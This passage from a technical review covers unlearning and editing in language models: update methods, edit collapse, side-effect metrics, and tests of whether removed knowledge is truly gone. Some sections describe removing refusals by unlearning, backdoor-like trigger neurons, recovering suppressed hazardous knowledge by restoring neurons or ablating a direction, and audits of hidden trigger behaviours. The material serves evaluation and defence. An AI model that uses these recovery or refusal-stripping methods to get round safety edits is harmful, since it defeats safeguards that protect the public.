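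The inner product of *g* with $g_R$ is ‖$g_R$‖(1 − cos φ), where φ is the angle between $g_R$ and $g_F$. This is never negative, and for the same reason the inner product of *g* with $g_F$ is never positive. A small enough step therefore lowers the retain loss and raises the forget loss, unless $g_R$ and $g_F$ point in exactly the same direction.

The forget part of this update always has length 1, so it doesn't shrink as the model forgets, and the learning rate has to control the strength of the edit. Every ten steps, NGDiff measures the retain loss slightly ahead of and behind the current weights, fits a parabola to the results, and sets the learning rate to reach the parabola's lowest point. On Phi-1.5, a fixed rate of 0.00001 failed to remove the text the model was meant to forget, and a rate of 0.0001 cut performance on retained questions to about half. With the automatic rate, the model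 reproduced almost none of the text it was meant to forget and scored 0.75 on retained questions.

On all five models, NGDiff kept reproduction of forgotten text below 0.05. Its scores on retained questions were 0.75 for Phi-1.5, 0.43 for Falcon, 0.79 for GPT2-XL, 0.72 for Llama and nearly 1 for Mistral. NGDiff did much better than the three fixed values of *c* on every model except Falcon, where *c* = 0.9 did equally well. The automatic learning rate does not solve the problem for every loss. When Bu and colleagues added it to the fixed loss with *c* = 0.9 on Phi-1.5, reproduction of forgotten text fell from 0.81 to 0.20, but the score on retained questions also fell, from 0.99 to 0.42.

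### One gradient and one layer

An editor can reduce the whole problem to a single number. Cai, Tan and Asif (2025), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, compute the forget and retain gradients once, on the original model, and choose one layer to change. Their method, SLUG, gives each layer *l* two scores:

$$\text{importance}(l) = \frac{\|\nabla_{\theta_l} L_f\|}{\|\theta_l\|}, \qquad \text{alignment}(l) = \cos\big(\nabla_{\theta_l} L_f,\; \nabla_{\theta_l} L_r\big)$$

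A good layer has high importance and an alignment near zero, so changing it affects the target strongly and other data little. SLUG keeps the layers that no other layer beats on both scores. It then moves a layer's weights in a straight line along the forget gradient. A binary search with ten trials finds a step size that removes the target without hurting the retained abilities, so there is no learning rate or number of steps to tune. The search assumes that a larger step removes more of the target.

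Cai and colleagues tested SLUG mainly on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, by making it forget celebrities. The percentages below show how accurately CLIP recognises the forgotten person, everyday objects from the ImageNet collection, and other celebrities.

| Edit | Forgotten person | Objects | Other celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Gradient ascent, higher learning rate | 0.0 | 35.9 | 24.9 |
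| Gradient ascent, lower learning rate | 0.0 | 60.0 | 53.9 |
| One step, one random layer | 0.0 | 33.4 | 52.9 |
| One step, all layers | 0.0 | 59.7 | 53.7 |
| SLUG | 0.0 | 60.0 | 58.3 |

The two rows for gradient ascent differ only in learning rate, by a factor of ten, yet one edit ruined the model and the other did little harm to object recognition. Updating a random layer was much worse than updating all of them, just as a bad mask is much worse than updating both weights in the two-weight model. SLUG's advantage over the all-layer update is almost entirely in recognising other celebrities. The retain set was a general sample of about 7,900 captioned images, which may have represented those people poorly. That fits the idea that a mask protects what the retain set misses. But SLUG also takes only one uncorrected gradient step, so its choice of layer may partly make up for a crude optimiser.

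SLUG also worked on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Across ten celebrities, the share of pictures in which the model named the person fell from 99.5% to 2.8% on average, and its score on MMBench, a general test, fell from 63.0 to 60.0. Cai and colleagues used 5% of the CLIP test set to choose the step size, which slightly inflates the results. The edit changed only the part of the model that processes images, and they did not test text-only models. SLUG takes little compute, so it is a reasonable first experiment on a text model, but it is not yet proven there.

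### When edits accumulate

Developers seldom edit a model only once. In the quadratic model, two successive edits do a total damage of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_1^{\top}H\Delta_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_2^{\top}H\Delta_2 + \Delta_1^{\top}H\Delta_2$$

The last term depends on how much the edits push the weights in the same direction. Ten edits that each do 0.01 of damage add up to 0.1 if they don't interact, but to 1.0 if all ten are identical. A developer who compares each edit with a frozen copy taken just before it would measure 0.01 every time and miss the total. The damage limit should therefore apply to the distance from the original model.

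Early work on fact editing found that models could collapse after a few edits. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) reports that MEND, which trains a second network to produce the edits, caused sharp drops in performance after 10 to 20 of them. It traces such drops to the condition number of the edited matrix, which measures how much the matrix can magnify a small disturbance. This number grew with each edit, so later edits did more harm. Some collapses came from a flaw in the original ROME code. According to *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), a single bad edit could ruin GPT-J under that code, while a corrected version made 5,000 edits in sequence without collapse.

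Collapse still happens with later methods and models. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) applied 2,000 MEMIT edits to a Llama 3 model in 20 rounds of 100. General abilities and edit success both held steady at first, then fell rapidly after round 10 and almost vanished. A developer testing the model after 500 edits would have seen little sign of the coming collapse.

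Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several methods.

| Method | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.8% | 9.8 |
| MEMIT | 60.5% | 11.5 |
| LoRA, cautious settings | 62.8% | 29.0 |
| LoRA, stronger settings | 61.0% | 39.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.5% | 30.7 |

AlphaEdit reduced MMLU scores almost to the level of random guessing, even though its null-space projection is meant to protect other knowledge. On Mistral-7B, MEMIT and the stronger LoRA settings had a similar effect, with scores of 24.3% and 21.3%. The models in these runs still gave every edited fact correctly, so testing only edit success would have missed the damage in all three. Anand estimated the preserved keys for MEMIT and AlphaEdit from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000. This may have hurt AlphaEdit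 in particular, because its projection allows changes in any direction that the sample hardly uses.

MMLU alone can miss damage from an edit. In the cautious LoRA run, the MMLU score didn't change, but perplexity tripled. Accuracy also fell from 59% to 47% in a test where the model had to answer from a mixture of correct, outdated and misleading documents.

Repeated unlearning is also difficult because a later edit can bring back what an earlier one removed. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, store the main directions of the activations that each earlier forget set produced, and project every later gradient away from them. Ronchetti used the same projection to protect harmless knowledge, but here it stops later training from restoring the deleted material or pushing further along directions that are already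 damaged. Belieni and colleagues project the retain gradient too, because ordinary training on retain data can also revive forgotten content. With Adam, the projection has to be applied to the final step, because Adam rescales each weight's update separately and would undo a projection of the raw gradient.

The method reportedly preserved utility across successive requests on TOFU and RWKU without weakening forgetting. The guarantee covers only the stored directions, so it may not cover a paraphrase of a forgotten text. Each request also leaves fewer dimensions available for later ones. If a matrix has 4,096 input dimensions and every request uses 64 of them, none remain after 64 requests.

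This approach suits privacy requests, where the developer may have to delete the forget set after using it. A developer who is removing harmful behaviour can usually keep the old forget sets, combine them with the new one, and edit the original model again. That takes longer than a small additional edit, but it balances all the removals in one optimisation and avoids further edits to a damaged model.

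## Measuring side effects

Damage from an edit tends to be greatest in areas closely related to the target, where standard benchmarks have few questions. A thorough evaluation therefore starts with general benchmarks, then tests subjects related to the one removed and traits that the edit was not meant to change. Checking whether the target itself is gone requires separate tests for hidden knowledge.

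### General benchmarks

MMLU is the usual first check, often alongside tests of mathematics or instruction following. These benchmarks detect severe damage but are less sensitive to moderate damage. One reason is that a model may still pick the right option in a multiple-choice test when it can no longer write a good answer. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) reports results for Mistral-7B edited with LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with irrelevant replacement answers. The MMLU score fell only from 53.5% to 51.2%, but the score on MT-Bench, where a language model grades written answers out of 10, fell from 6.7 to 5.1. A general evaluation therefore needs at least one test in which the model writes its answers.

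A benchmark also stops being useful evidence once its questions are in the retain set. The same edit raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 56.0% to 60.7%, probably because Ko and colleagues had used its 817 questions as their retain set.

### Perplexity and KL divergence on ordinary text

Perplexity is *e* raised to the average cross-entropy per token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Measuring perplexity requires only ordinary text, and it can reveal damage that MMLU doesn't. In Anand's cautious LoRA run, perplexity tripled while the MMLU score stayed the same.

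A rise in perplexity is hard to interpret. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, used gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B and compared perplexity with accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same passages. On passages unrelated to the forget set, perplexity rose to 2.3 times its old value, but accuracy fell only from 59.0% to 56.2%. On the forget set itself, perplexity rose fivefold and accuracy fell from 61.4% to 52.1%. Perplexity rose more where accuracy fell more, but the size of the rise greatly overstated the loss of knowledge. Perplexity can also understate side effects, because a model's refusals or factual consistency can change while its perplexity holds steady.

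KL divergence from the frozen copy is more sensitive, but its average can hide large changes at a few tokens. An average of 0.01 per token could come from a tiny change at every token or from a divergence of 1 at one token in a hundred, which might be a serious fault in one kind of answer. An editor should therefore report a high percentile, such as the 99th, as well as the mean. Wikipedia passages contain few refusals and little advice to users, so the editor should also measure the divergence on answers to ordinary chat prompts. KL divergence measures how much a model's predictions have changed, so other tests are needed to determine whether the change is harmful.

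### Neighbouring subjects

After an edit that removes hazardous biology, the knowledge most at risk is harmless biology, such as how vaccines work. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measure how the damage changes with distance from the target. If *U*(θ, *c*) is a model's accuracy on topic *c*, they define the ripple effect at distance *x* as the average loss of accuracy over all topics at that distance:

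$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c':\,d(c,c')=x}\big[U(\theta_0, c') - U(\theta, c')\big]$$

The test was built from WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. A language model named the topic of each question, which gave 584 distinct topics. For each topic, a search system retrieved the 1,000 closest Wikipedia articles, and the language model wrote five multiple-choice questions from the facts in each article, for a final total of 352,961 questions. The search ranking is a rough measure of distance. For example, the closest article to "Agent Orange" is about an album of that name. But when human raters compared a topic close to the target with a distant one, they agreed with the ranking 85–97% of the time.

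Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods, including RMU and circuit breakers, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All eight did the most damage near the target, and the damage usually faded with distance from it. The exceptions were TAR, which trains against a simulated attacker, and gradient ascent with a retain loss, both of which caused steep losses at every distance. Earlier MMLU evaluations of the same eight edited models had reported only minimal losses.

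The curves looked almost the same on other models, so Rinberg and colleagues suggest that they are a property of the method. The evidence is thin, because they repeated the test with only two methods, one of them on a single additional model. Accuracy fell much less on the closest neighbours than on the WMDP questions themselves. Rinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods suppress particular wordings and leave the underlying concepts intact. But many of the neighbouring questions concern harmless facts that an editor would want the model to keep.

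### Knowledge holes

Fixed benchmarks can miss the damage a particular edit does, so Ko and colleagues search each edited model for "knowledge holes". A knowledge hole is a valid question, not answered in the forget set, that the original model answers well and the edited model answers badly.

They search for side effects in two ways. For adjacent knowledge, a language model takes keywords from the forget set and writes harmless questions about them. If a forget example explains how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, the keyword "mix" might lead to a question about cooking. For what they call latent knowledge, they use reinforcement learning to train Llama-2-7B to write questions that the edited model fails. A valid question earns up to 10 points, with the most when the edited model answers in gibberish, plus a bonus for variety. They keep only questions that earned all 10 points, then remove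 those that overlap with the forget set and thin out near-duplicates.

A language model graded every answer from 1 to 10. The table shows the share of answers that got the lowest grade after each edit, and the MMLU score before and after it. The RMU edit removed hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B. The other edits removed harmful answers from Mistral-7B, using 50 examples.

| Edit | Adjacent questions failed | Latent questions failed | MMLU |
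|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| NPO with retain loss | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5% → 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5% → 57.4% |

Before the edits, none of the adjacent questions and at most 1% of the latent ones got the lowest grade. After the RMU edit, the model failed 74 of 75 latent questions (98.7%), but the search had kept those questions because the edited model failed them. They show that such failures exist, including one on how virology relates to medicine and molecular biology, not how often a user would see them. The adjacent questions, of which the RMU model failed 48 of 105, are better evidence of how common the problem is, because Ko and colleagues generated them without reference to the edited model.

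Training on the holes, the questions the edited model had failed, didn't solve the problem. When Ko and colleagues trained the LLMU model further on these questions with a KL term, it answered them well again, but the share of harmful answers on the forget set rose from zero to 90%. With ordinary prediction loss, the share rose to only 10%, but a new search found more holes, and 65.5% of the answers to those questions got the lowest grade. They also added the known holes to the retain set and repeated the edit. After three rounds, a new search still produced questions that the model failed 91.7% of the time. An editor who trains on the holes has to repeat the search, because the old questions are no longer a fair test.

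*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives preliminary evidence of similar holes in models that also process images.

### Facts related to an edited fact

An edit to a single fact should change some related facts and leave others alone. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France, but should still give the same height. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the RippleEdits benchmark to test this. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), it covers six kinds of question, including logical consequences, other names for the same subject and facts that should not change. The benchmark doesn't check facts distant from the edit. Models do worst on questions that combine the edited fact with another one, and other research found that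 scores fall further as the number of steps rises. Cohen and colleagues found that the main editing methods often failed to carry a change through to related facts, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked best.

Specificity tests check for unwanted changes. The usual test prompts the model about neighbours of the edited subject. If an edit moves one Seattle landmark to Paris, for example, the test checks that the model still gives "Seattle" a higher probability than "Paris" for other Seattle landmarks. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) points out that this misses changes in the probability of any other word. Suppose the edit cuts the probability of "Seattle" for another landmark from 0.60 to 0.10 and raises "Portland" to 0.70. If "Paris" is at 0.02, the model still passes.

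Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*. They made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT and varied the weight given to preserving other knowledge. The table's first two scores compare the edited model with an answer key, and the last two compare it with the unedited model.

| Weight on protection | Exact answer | Old answer preferred | KL divergence | Same top token |
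|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 21.3% | 89.3% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 22.2% | 89.7% | 0.015 | 95.4% |
| 15,000 (usual setting) | 23.4% | 87.7% | 0.431 | 76.8% |
| 150 | 23.0% | 87.1% | 0.552 | 74.1% |

At the usual setting, editing changes the model's most likely next token for nearly a quarter of the questions, although it appears to have almost no side effects when measured by answer-key scores. On ZsRE, another set of facts, a model edited with a method called Adaedit had the same most likely token as the unedited model on only 13.8% of the questions, despite an apparent improvement in unrelated knowledge from 0.2% to 10.0% on the exact-answer score.

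The answer keys make side effects harder to measure. Before any edit, Llama's answers agreed with the key on only about a third of the ZsRE questions. Even on those, exact matches were rare, because "MIT" counts as wrong if the key says "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Comparing the edited model's answers directly with the original's avoids this, but Liu, Xu and colleagues compare only the first token, so a switch from "The" to "It" counts as much as a switch to the wrong city. The comparison works best as a filter, with a person or a language model then grading the answers that changed.

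### Harmless requests that look harmful

An edit meant to stop harmful answers may also make a model refuse innocent questions, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. XSTest is a common test for this. The refusal rate is easy to measure, but it misses other failures. RMU, for example, tends to produce gibberish instead of refusals, so a model edited with it could answer half of these questions with nonsense and still have a refusal rate of zero. Measuring side effects therefore requires grading the answers as well as counting the refusals.

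The refusal rate on harmless requests is also meaningful only alongside the rate on harmful ones. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna et al., 2025) used unlearning to remove refusals in one domain and then measured refusals elsewhere. In one run, a Qwen model's XSTest score, which measures refusals of harmless requests, fell from 51.5% to 10.5%. This would normally count as an improvement, but the same edit had cut the model's refusals of dangerous requests from 98% to 18%.

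### Refusal, honesty and other dispositions

Earlier research found that training a model to write insecure code could make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Mushtaq and colleagues tested whether unlearning could have a similar effect. When they removed refusals about cybersecurity from Mistral-7B, refusals of other dangerous requests fell from 94% to 64%. Removing refusals on general safety had a wider effect and cut refusals of biased requests from 96.5% to 39.5%. MMLU fell by 0.3 points in the first case and 1.1 in the second. These drops are small partly because the researchers only selected versions of the model that had lost less than 3% on five MMLU subjects. The results still show that a stopping rule based on MMLU does not protect against this kind of side effect.

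These edits used no retain set. Repeating them with a retain set that included refusals from the affected domains restored refusals in some domains but not all. The first general safety edit had cut Mistral's refusal rate on cybersecurity requests from 67% to 10%, and with the retain set the rate was 69.5%. The refusal rate on biased requests recovered only to 56.5%.

It is doubtful whether this is emergent misalignment, which *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes from a general weakening of refusals. Mushtaq and colleagues measured only refusals. Most developers edit in the opposite direction, to make a model safer, and this study provides no evidence that such edits make a model malicious. It does suggest that refusals in different domains depend on some of the same parts of a model. Editors should therefore test refusals in every domain after any edit that affects how readily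 a model refuses.

There is less evidence about honesty, although Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' edit against sexist answers also changed how often Llama lied on request. Scores for such traits depend heavily on how the answers are graded. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites research in which emergent misalignment scores for identical answers shifted substantially when the judge or its threshold changed. The scores also did not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper's own benchmark compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one. An editor can make a similar comparison by repeating the edit with a harmless forget set of the same size. Any change that appears in both runs probably comes from the editing process rather than the content removed.

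### Predicting damage before the edit

In June 2026, Su and colleagues tried to predict side effects without running the edit. They used a small language model to turn passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into vectors. They grouped the vectors into ten subject clusters and discarded passages that fitted none of them. From each cluster they drew ten forget sets of 50 passages, each with a separate retain set of the same size.

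They then tried to make Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B forget each of the 100 sets with gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. They measured how much perplexity rose on the forget set, on other passages from the same cluster, and on passages from the other nine clusters. For every combination of model and method, perplexity rose most on the forget set and least on the other clusters, on average. Gradient ascent on Llama multiplied perplexity by 5.2 on the forget set, by 3.8 in the rest of the cluster and by 2.4 elsewhere. NPO and UNDIAL raised it by at most 65% on the forget set, so they caused less damage but also less forgetting.

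To compare edits of different strengths, Su and colleagues divide the damage to an evaluation set *e* by the effect on the forget set *f*:

$$\rho = \frac{\ln(\mathrm{PPL}_e^{after}/\mathrm{PPL}_e^{before})}{\ln(\mathrm{PPL}_f^{after}/\mathrm{PPL}_f^{before})}$$

A value of 0 means the edit did not harm performance on the evaluation set, and 1 means it harmed it as much as performance on the target. The averages for gradient ascent on Llama give about ln 3.8/ln 5.2 = 0.81 within the cluster and ln 2.4/ln 5.2 = 0.53 outside it, so that edit was barely selective.

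The predictor estimates ρ from 80 features of the two sets of text, such as passage length, variety of vocabulary and the distance between their average vectors. Su and colleagues trained three types of regression model on nine clusters, leaving out each in turn for a first test, and kept a tenth cluster for a final test. The best type for each case explained 53–87% of the variance in the first test and 58–89% in the final test. But the best type varied, and an editor wouldn't know in advance which one to use. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the three types explained between 26% and 75% of the variance in the final test.

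The paper gives conflicting figures for how well the predictor ranks cases by risk. The rank correlation for gradient ascent is as high as 0.93 in the main results, but 0.54 in a control experiment on Llama that used the same procedure. The distance between the average vectors was the strongest single feature. In the control experiment, features based on the average vectors alone gave rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.60, compared with 0.54 to 0.59 for the full predictor.

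Training the predictor takes dozens of real unlearning runs for each model and method, so it would only be worthwhile for a developer with many removal requests to compare. For a single edit, calculating the distances takes almost no compute and shows which subjects to test most carefully. Su and colleagues didn't test RMU, hazardous knowledge or dispositions.

### Comparing the models' internal features

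MNEME looks for side effects by comparing the activations of the original and edited models. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *REVIVING YOUR MNEME*, run about 200 million tokens of general text through both models and record their activations at layer 14. They then train a crosscoder, a network with one encoder *E* and a separate decoder for each model:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(E([a_0; a])\big), \qquad \hat a_0 = z D_0, \qquad \hat a = z D$$

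Here $a_0$ and *a* are the original and edited models' activations, and *z* is a list of roughly 100,000 features. For each input, TopK sets all but about 100 of them to zero. The crosscoder has to rebuild both activations from the remaining features, which encourages each feature to stand for something specific, such as statistical significance.

The next step is to find out which features the edit strengthened or weakened. For feature *j*, the researchers leave it out of the reconstruction and calculate how much of its decoder vector $d_j$ is needed to fill the gap:

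$$\beta_j = \frac{d_j\cdot(a - \hat a_{-j})}{\|d_j\|^2}$$

The researchers estimate each feature's strength, β, in each model. A feature with a β of 0.9 in the original model and 0.1 in the edited one has become much weaker. For unlearning, they use a simpler measure, comparing the lengths of the feature's two decoder vectors. A language model then reads the texts that activate each changed feature most strongly, describes what they have in common and assigns the feature to a subject.

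Kassem and colleagues used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from three models, then checked whether the subjects MNEME flagged matched the MMLU subjects whose scores had fallen. They report accuracies of 92%, 96% and 98%, compared with 47% for random guessing, although they claim only "up to 95%" in the abstract. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the method finds most of the damage. If only a tenth of the subjects had declined, a method that flagged none would be 90% accurate. In a separate test on a model trained to write insecure code, MNEME was 92.2% accurate but found only 63% of the subjects that had declined.

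MNEME's results for changes in behaviour are weaker. Its accuracy at detecting emergent misalignment is given as 68.2% in the results table but 50% in the introduction. For ordinary fine-tuning that weakened safety, MNEME was 92.9% accurate, while GPT-4o reached 94.1% just by guessing likely side effects. The unlearning test also used MMLU to decide what counted as damage, so it can't show that MNEME finds anything MMLU misses. An editor can still use the flagged features as suggestions for new test questions.

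### Sampling error

A model's score on a benchmark depends partly on which questions happen to be in it. For an accuracy of *p* on *n* independent questions, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The commonly used version of the MMLU test set has 14,042 questions, so a score of 60% has a standard error of √(0.24/14,042), or about 0.4 percentage points. For a subject with 144 questions, such as college biology, the standard error at 60% is about 4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, so a score of 60% on such a subject is compatible with a true accuracy from about 52% to 68%.

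The difference between two models is even less certain if we treat their scores as independent. Ko and colleagues' RMU edit lowered MMLU by 1.1 points. The standard error of that difference would be about 0.6 points, so the drop could be due to chance. But both models answered the same questions, and those that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about the difference. Only questions where the outcome changed matter. If the edited model newly fails *b* questions and newly passes *c*, then

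$$\text{drop} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Ko and colleagues don't report how many answers changed in each direction, but suppose for illustration that *b* = 421 and *c* = 267, which would give the same drop of 1.1 points. The standard error would then be only 0.19 points, and the 95% interval would run from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the drop would clearly be real. Readers can do this calculation themselves when both counts are published.

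A precise average can still hide the loss of an entire subject. If accuracy on college biology fell from 70% to 25%, the overall MMLU score would fall by less than half a point. Publishing all 57 subject scores would reveal the drop, but about three subjects would show a statistically significant change at the 5% level by chance alone. Whoever edits the model should therefore name the subjects most at risk before the edit and treat unexpected changes in other subjects as a reason for further tests.

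Small test sets can also miss real damage. If an edit changes the outcome on 10% of questions, a paired test needs about 7.84 × 0.10/0.03² ≈ 870 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 3 percentage points in accuracy. It needs more if several questions come from the same article, as in RippleBench, because an edit that removes knowledge of the article may make the model fail all of them. None of these calculations accounts for variation between training runs. Measuring that variation requires repeating the edit with different random seeds.

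### A minimum report

An editor should publish at least the following results for both the original and the edited model.

| Test | What to publish |
|---|---|
| General ability | MMLU overall and by subject, and one test with written answers |
| Ordinary text | Perplexity, and the mean and 99th percentile of the KL divergence, on general text and chat answers |
| Neighbouring subjects | Accuracy at several distances from the target on about 900 questions or more, and grades for a sample of written answers |
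| Related facts, if the edit changes facts | Accuracy on two-step questions, and how often the most likely token changed for neighbouring facts |
| Refusals | Rates for harmful requests in every domain and for harmless look-alikes, with the share of coherent answers |
| Other dispositions | Honesty and sycophancy scores, with the judge and threshold used |

The test questions must not overlap with the forget set, the retain set or the examples used to choose settings. Each accuracy or refusal rate should come with a count of the answers that changed in each direction and a confidence interval for the difference between the original and edited models. At least three runs with different seeds would give a rough idea of how much the results vary. The editor should also set the largest acceptable decline on each test before seeing the results, and report it.

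## Testing whether the behaviour is gone or only suppressed

A model that fails every question about a removed subject may have lost the knowledge, or may still have it but no longer show it. Training doesn't favour either outcome, because the removal loss can fall just as far in both cases. RMU, for example, can reduce the WMDP score to chance while changing only three layers, and the other layers still store whatever they stored before the edit.

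Multiple-choice scores can also fall because a model stops answering in the required format. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions and counted any reply in the wrong format as a guess, scored at 25%, so a model that has stopped answering with a letter gets the same score as a model with no knowledge of the subject. Answer formats explained the low accuracy of some of the edited models.

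### Stronger evidence than a score

The easiest check is to ask for the same knowledge in other ways, such as by rephrasing the questions, using another language, or asking for a written answer instead of a multiple-choice letter. Some of Guo and colleagues' basketball edits failed this test because the models avoided the answer only in the format used for training. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the knowledge might still appear in a format nobody has thought to try.

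An evaluator can also ignore what the model says and look at how likely it finds each possible answer. For an answer *a* of |*a*| tokens to a question *x*, a common score is the average log-probability per token:

$$s(a) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|}\ln \pi_\theta(a_t\mid x, a_{<t})$$

Without the division by length, short answers would have an advantage. Suppose an edited model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.004 and three wrong answers of the same length 0.001 each. It will almost never write the correct answer unprompted, but that answer is still four times as likely as each wrong one. If this happens on question after question, the model probably still contains the knowledge. Some correct answers rank first only because they are better worded, so the fairest comparison is with a similar model that was never trained on the material.

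A probe can be trained to predict the correct option from the activations at some layer. If it succeeds on new questions, the information reaches that layer even when the model never outputs it. However, a probe has its own weights and may learn part of the subject from its training questions. It may also detect information that the model no longer uses.

Relearning tests come closest to testing whether the weights still hold the removed material. The evaluator briefly trains the edited model on some of that material and measures how much comes back. If the test covers the same facts as the training, it shows only that the model can learn them again. Deeb and Roger (2024) therefore trained the model on some of the removed facts and tested it on others of the same kind that could not be inferred from the first group. For instance, knowing one person's date of birth doesn't help with a stranger's.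 If training on the first group restores the second, the weights must still have held the second group after the edit.

Their companion post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, describes the three methods they tested: gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and training the model on wrong multiple-choice options rewritten as plain statements. The unlearning data contained all the facts to be removed, but not in the test's multiple-choice format. Accuracy on the held-out facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to Ifeng's *Anthropic Exposes AI's Fake Forgetting* (2026), a Chinese press account of later work.

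A ratio like this can overstate how much accuracy the attack restored, because it includes correct guesses. If a model scored 70% before unlearning and 61.6% after the attack, the ratio would be 88%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions from both scores lowers it to (61.6 − 25)/(70 − 25), or 81%. Without this correction, a model that only guessed would still have a ratio of 25/70, or 36%.

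For a disposition such as flattery, the evaluator can compare the model's probability of giving a flattering answer with that of giving an impartial one, or check whether a little training on flattery in one subject brings it back in others.

### The 23 models

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which examined public models that others had trained to forget cybersecurity material. Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, reports that they tested 23 models on WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions. By the standard multiple-choice score, accuracy had fallen towards chance while general performance held up. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions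 the original model had got right.

To find out why, they compared each neuron in an edited model with the same neuron before the edit. They found two mechanisms.

The first works like a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, in this case cybersecurity text. Infobae reports that certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times as strongly on such text as they did before the edit, but stay weak on other text. Their output adds noise to the residual stream and disrupts the calculation of the answer. The methods that score best on the standard test work this way, which is awkward because developers would normally use those scores to choose a method.

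An earlier analysis, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, described something similar in RMU, where the edit fills the residual stream with junk. It also found that some knowledge stayed inaccessible even after the junk was removed, so a disruptive edit may also have a deeper effect.

Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR all showed the second mechanism, suppression in the last layers. These models seem to compute the answer in the middle layers and suppress it just before the output. Ifeng reports that the edits did this by amplifying neurons that were already active on all text, by 3 to 50 times, and by hundreds of times in TAR. Because these neurons respond to all text, the edits also damage performance on text unrelated to cybersecurity.

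In some of the edited models, restoring a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made suppressed answers rank first again. Restoring random neurons had almost no effect. It seems unlikely that restoring so few neurons put the knowledge itself back, because a companion study had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons to delete a single fact, for 15 of the 18 facts it tested.

A further experiment avoids the objection because it restored nothing. In models edited with two methods called K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions shifted the activations in a particular direction. When Shone and Dunlap removed only that direction, the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. If those percentages refer to questions that the original model got right, the K-FADE and CUT models would not have counted among the 14, and the number of models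 in which the knowledge is only suppressed could be higher.

The companion study also gives an idea of what real deletion looks like. When the researchers intervened on the neurons that help a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model answered Borges instead of García Márquez. Borges fits the remaining clues, since he too was a famous Latin American writer. Clean deletion is hard partly because the same neuron can help recall several facts. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the output towards "John" both for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for questions about the author of the fourth Gospel.

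Comparing neurons can also help with dispositions. Shone and Dunlap had Claude Opus 5.5 audit each of 58 models three times for hidden behaviours added by further training, without telling it what the training had been. From outputs alone, it identified the behaviour correctly in 40% of the audits. This rose to 61% when it could also steer each model along the directions that training had changed most, and to 75% when it also had neuron readings. One model was trained to bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027, and the audit prompts never mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in its outputs. However, Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the audits, and the researchers knew the correct answers in advance. The audits also tested for behaviours that had been added, so they are only indirect evidence about detecting what an edit has left behind.

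The finding about the 14 models implies less than some headlines suggested. Ranking an answer first among four is much easier than planning an attack, and Shone and Dunlap didn't test whether the models could help anyone carry one out. They studied public research models, not Anthropic's commercial ones. As Inc. Russia notes, the experiments don't prove that full removal is impossible. For the other nine models, a low ranking could mean that the knowledge is gone or that it was disrupted more thoroughly, and the ranking alone isn't enough to tell which.

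### Recovery through prompts alone

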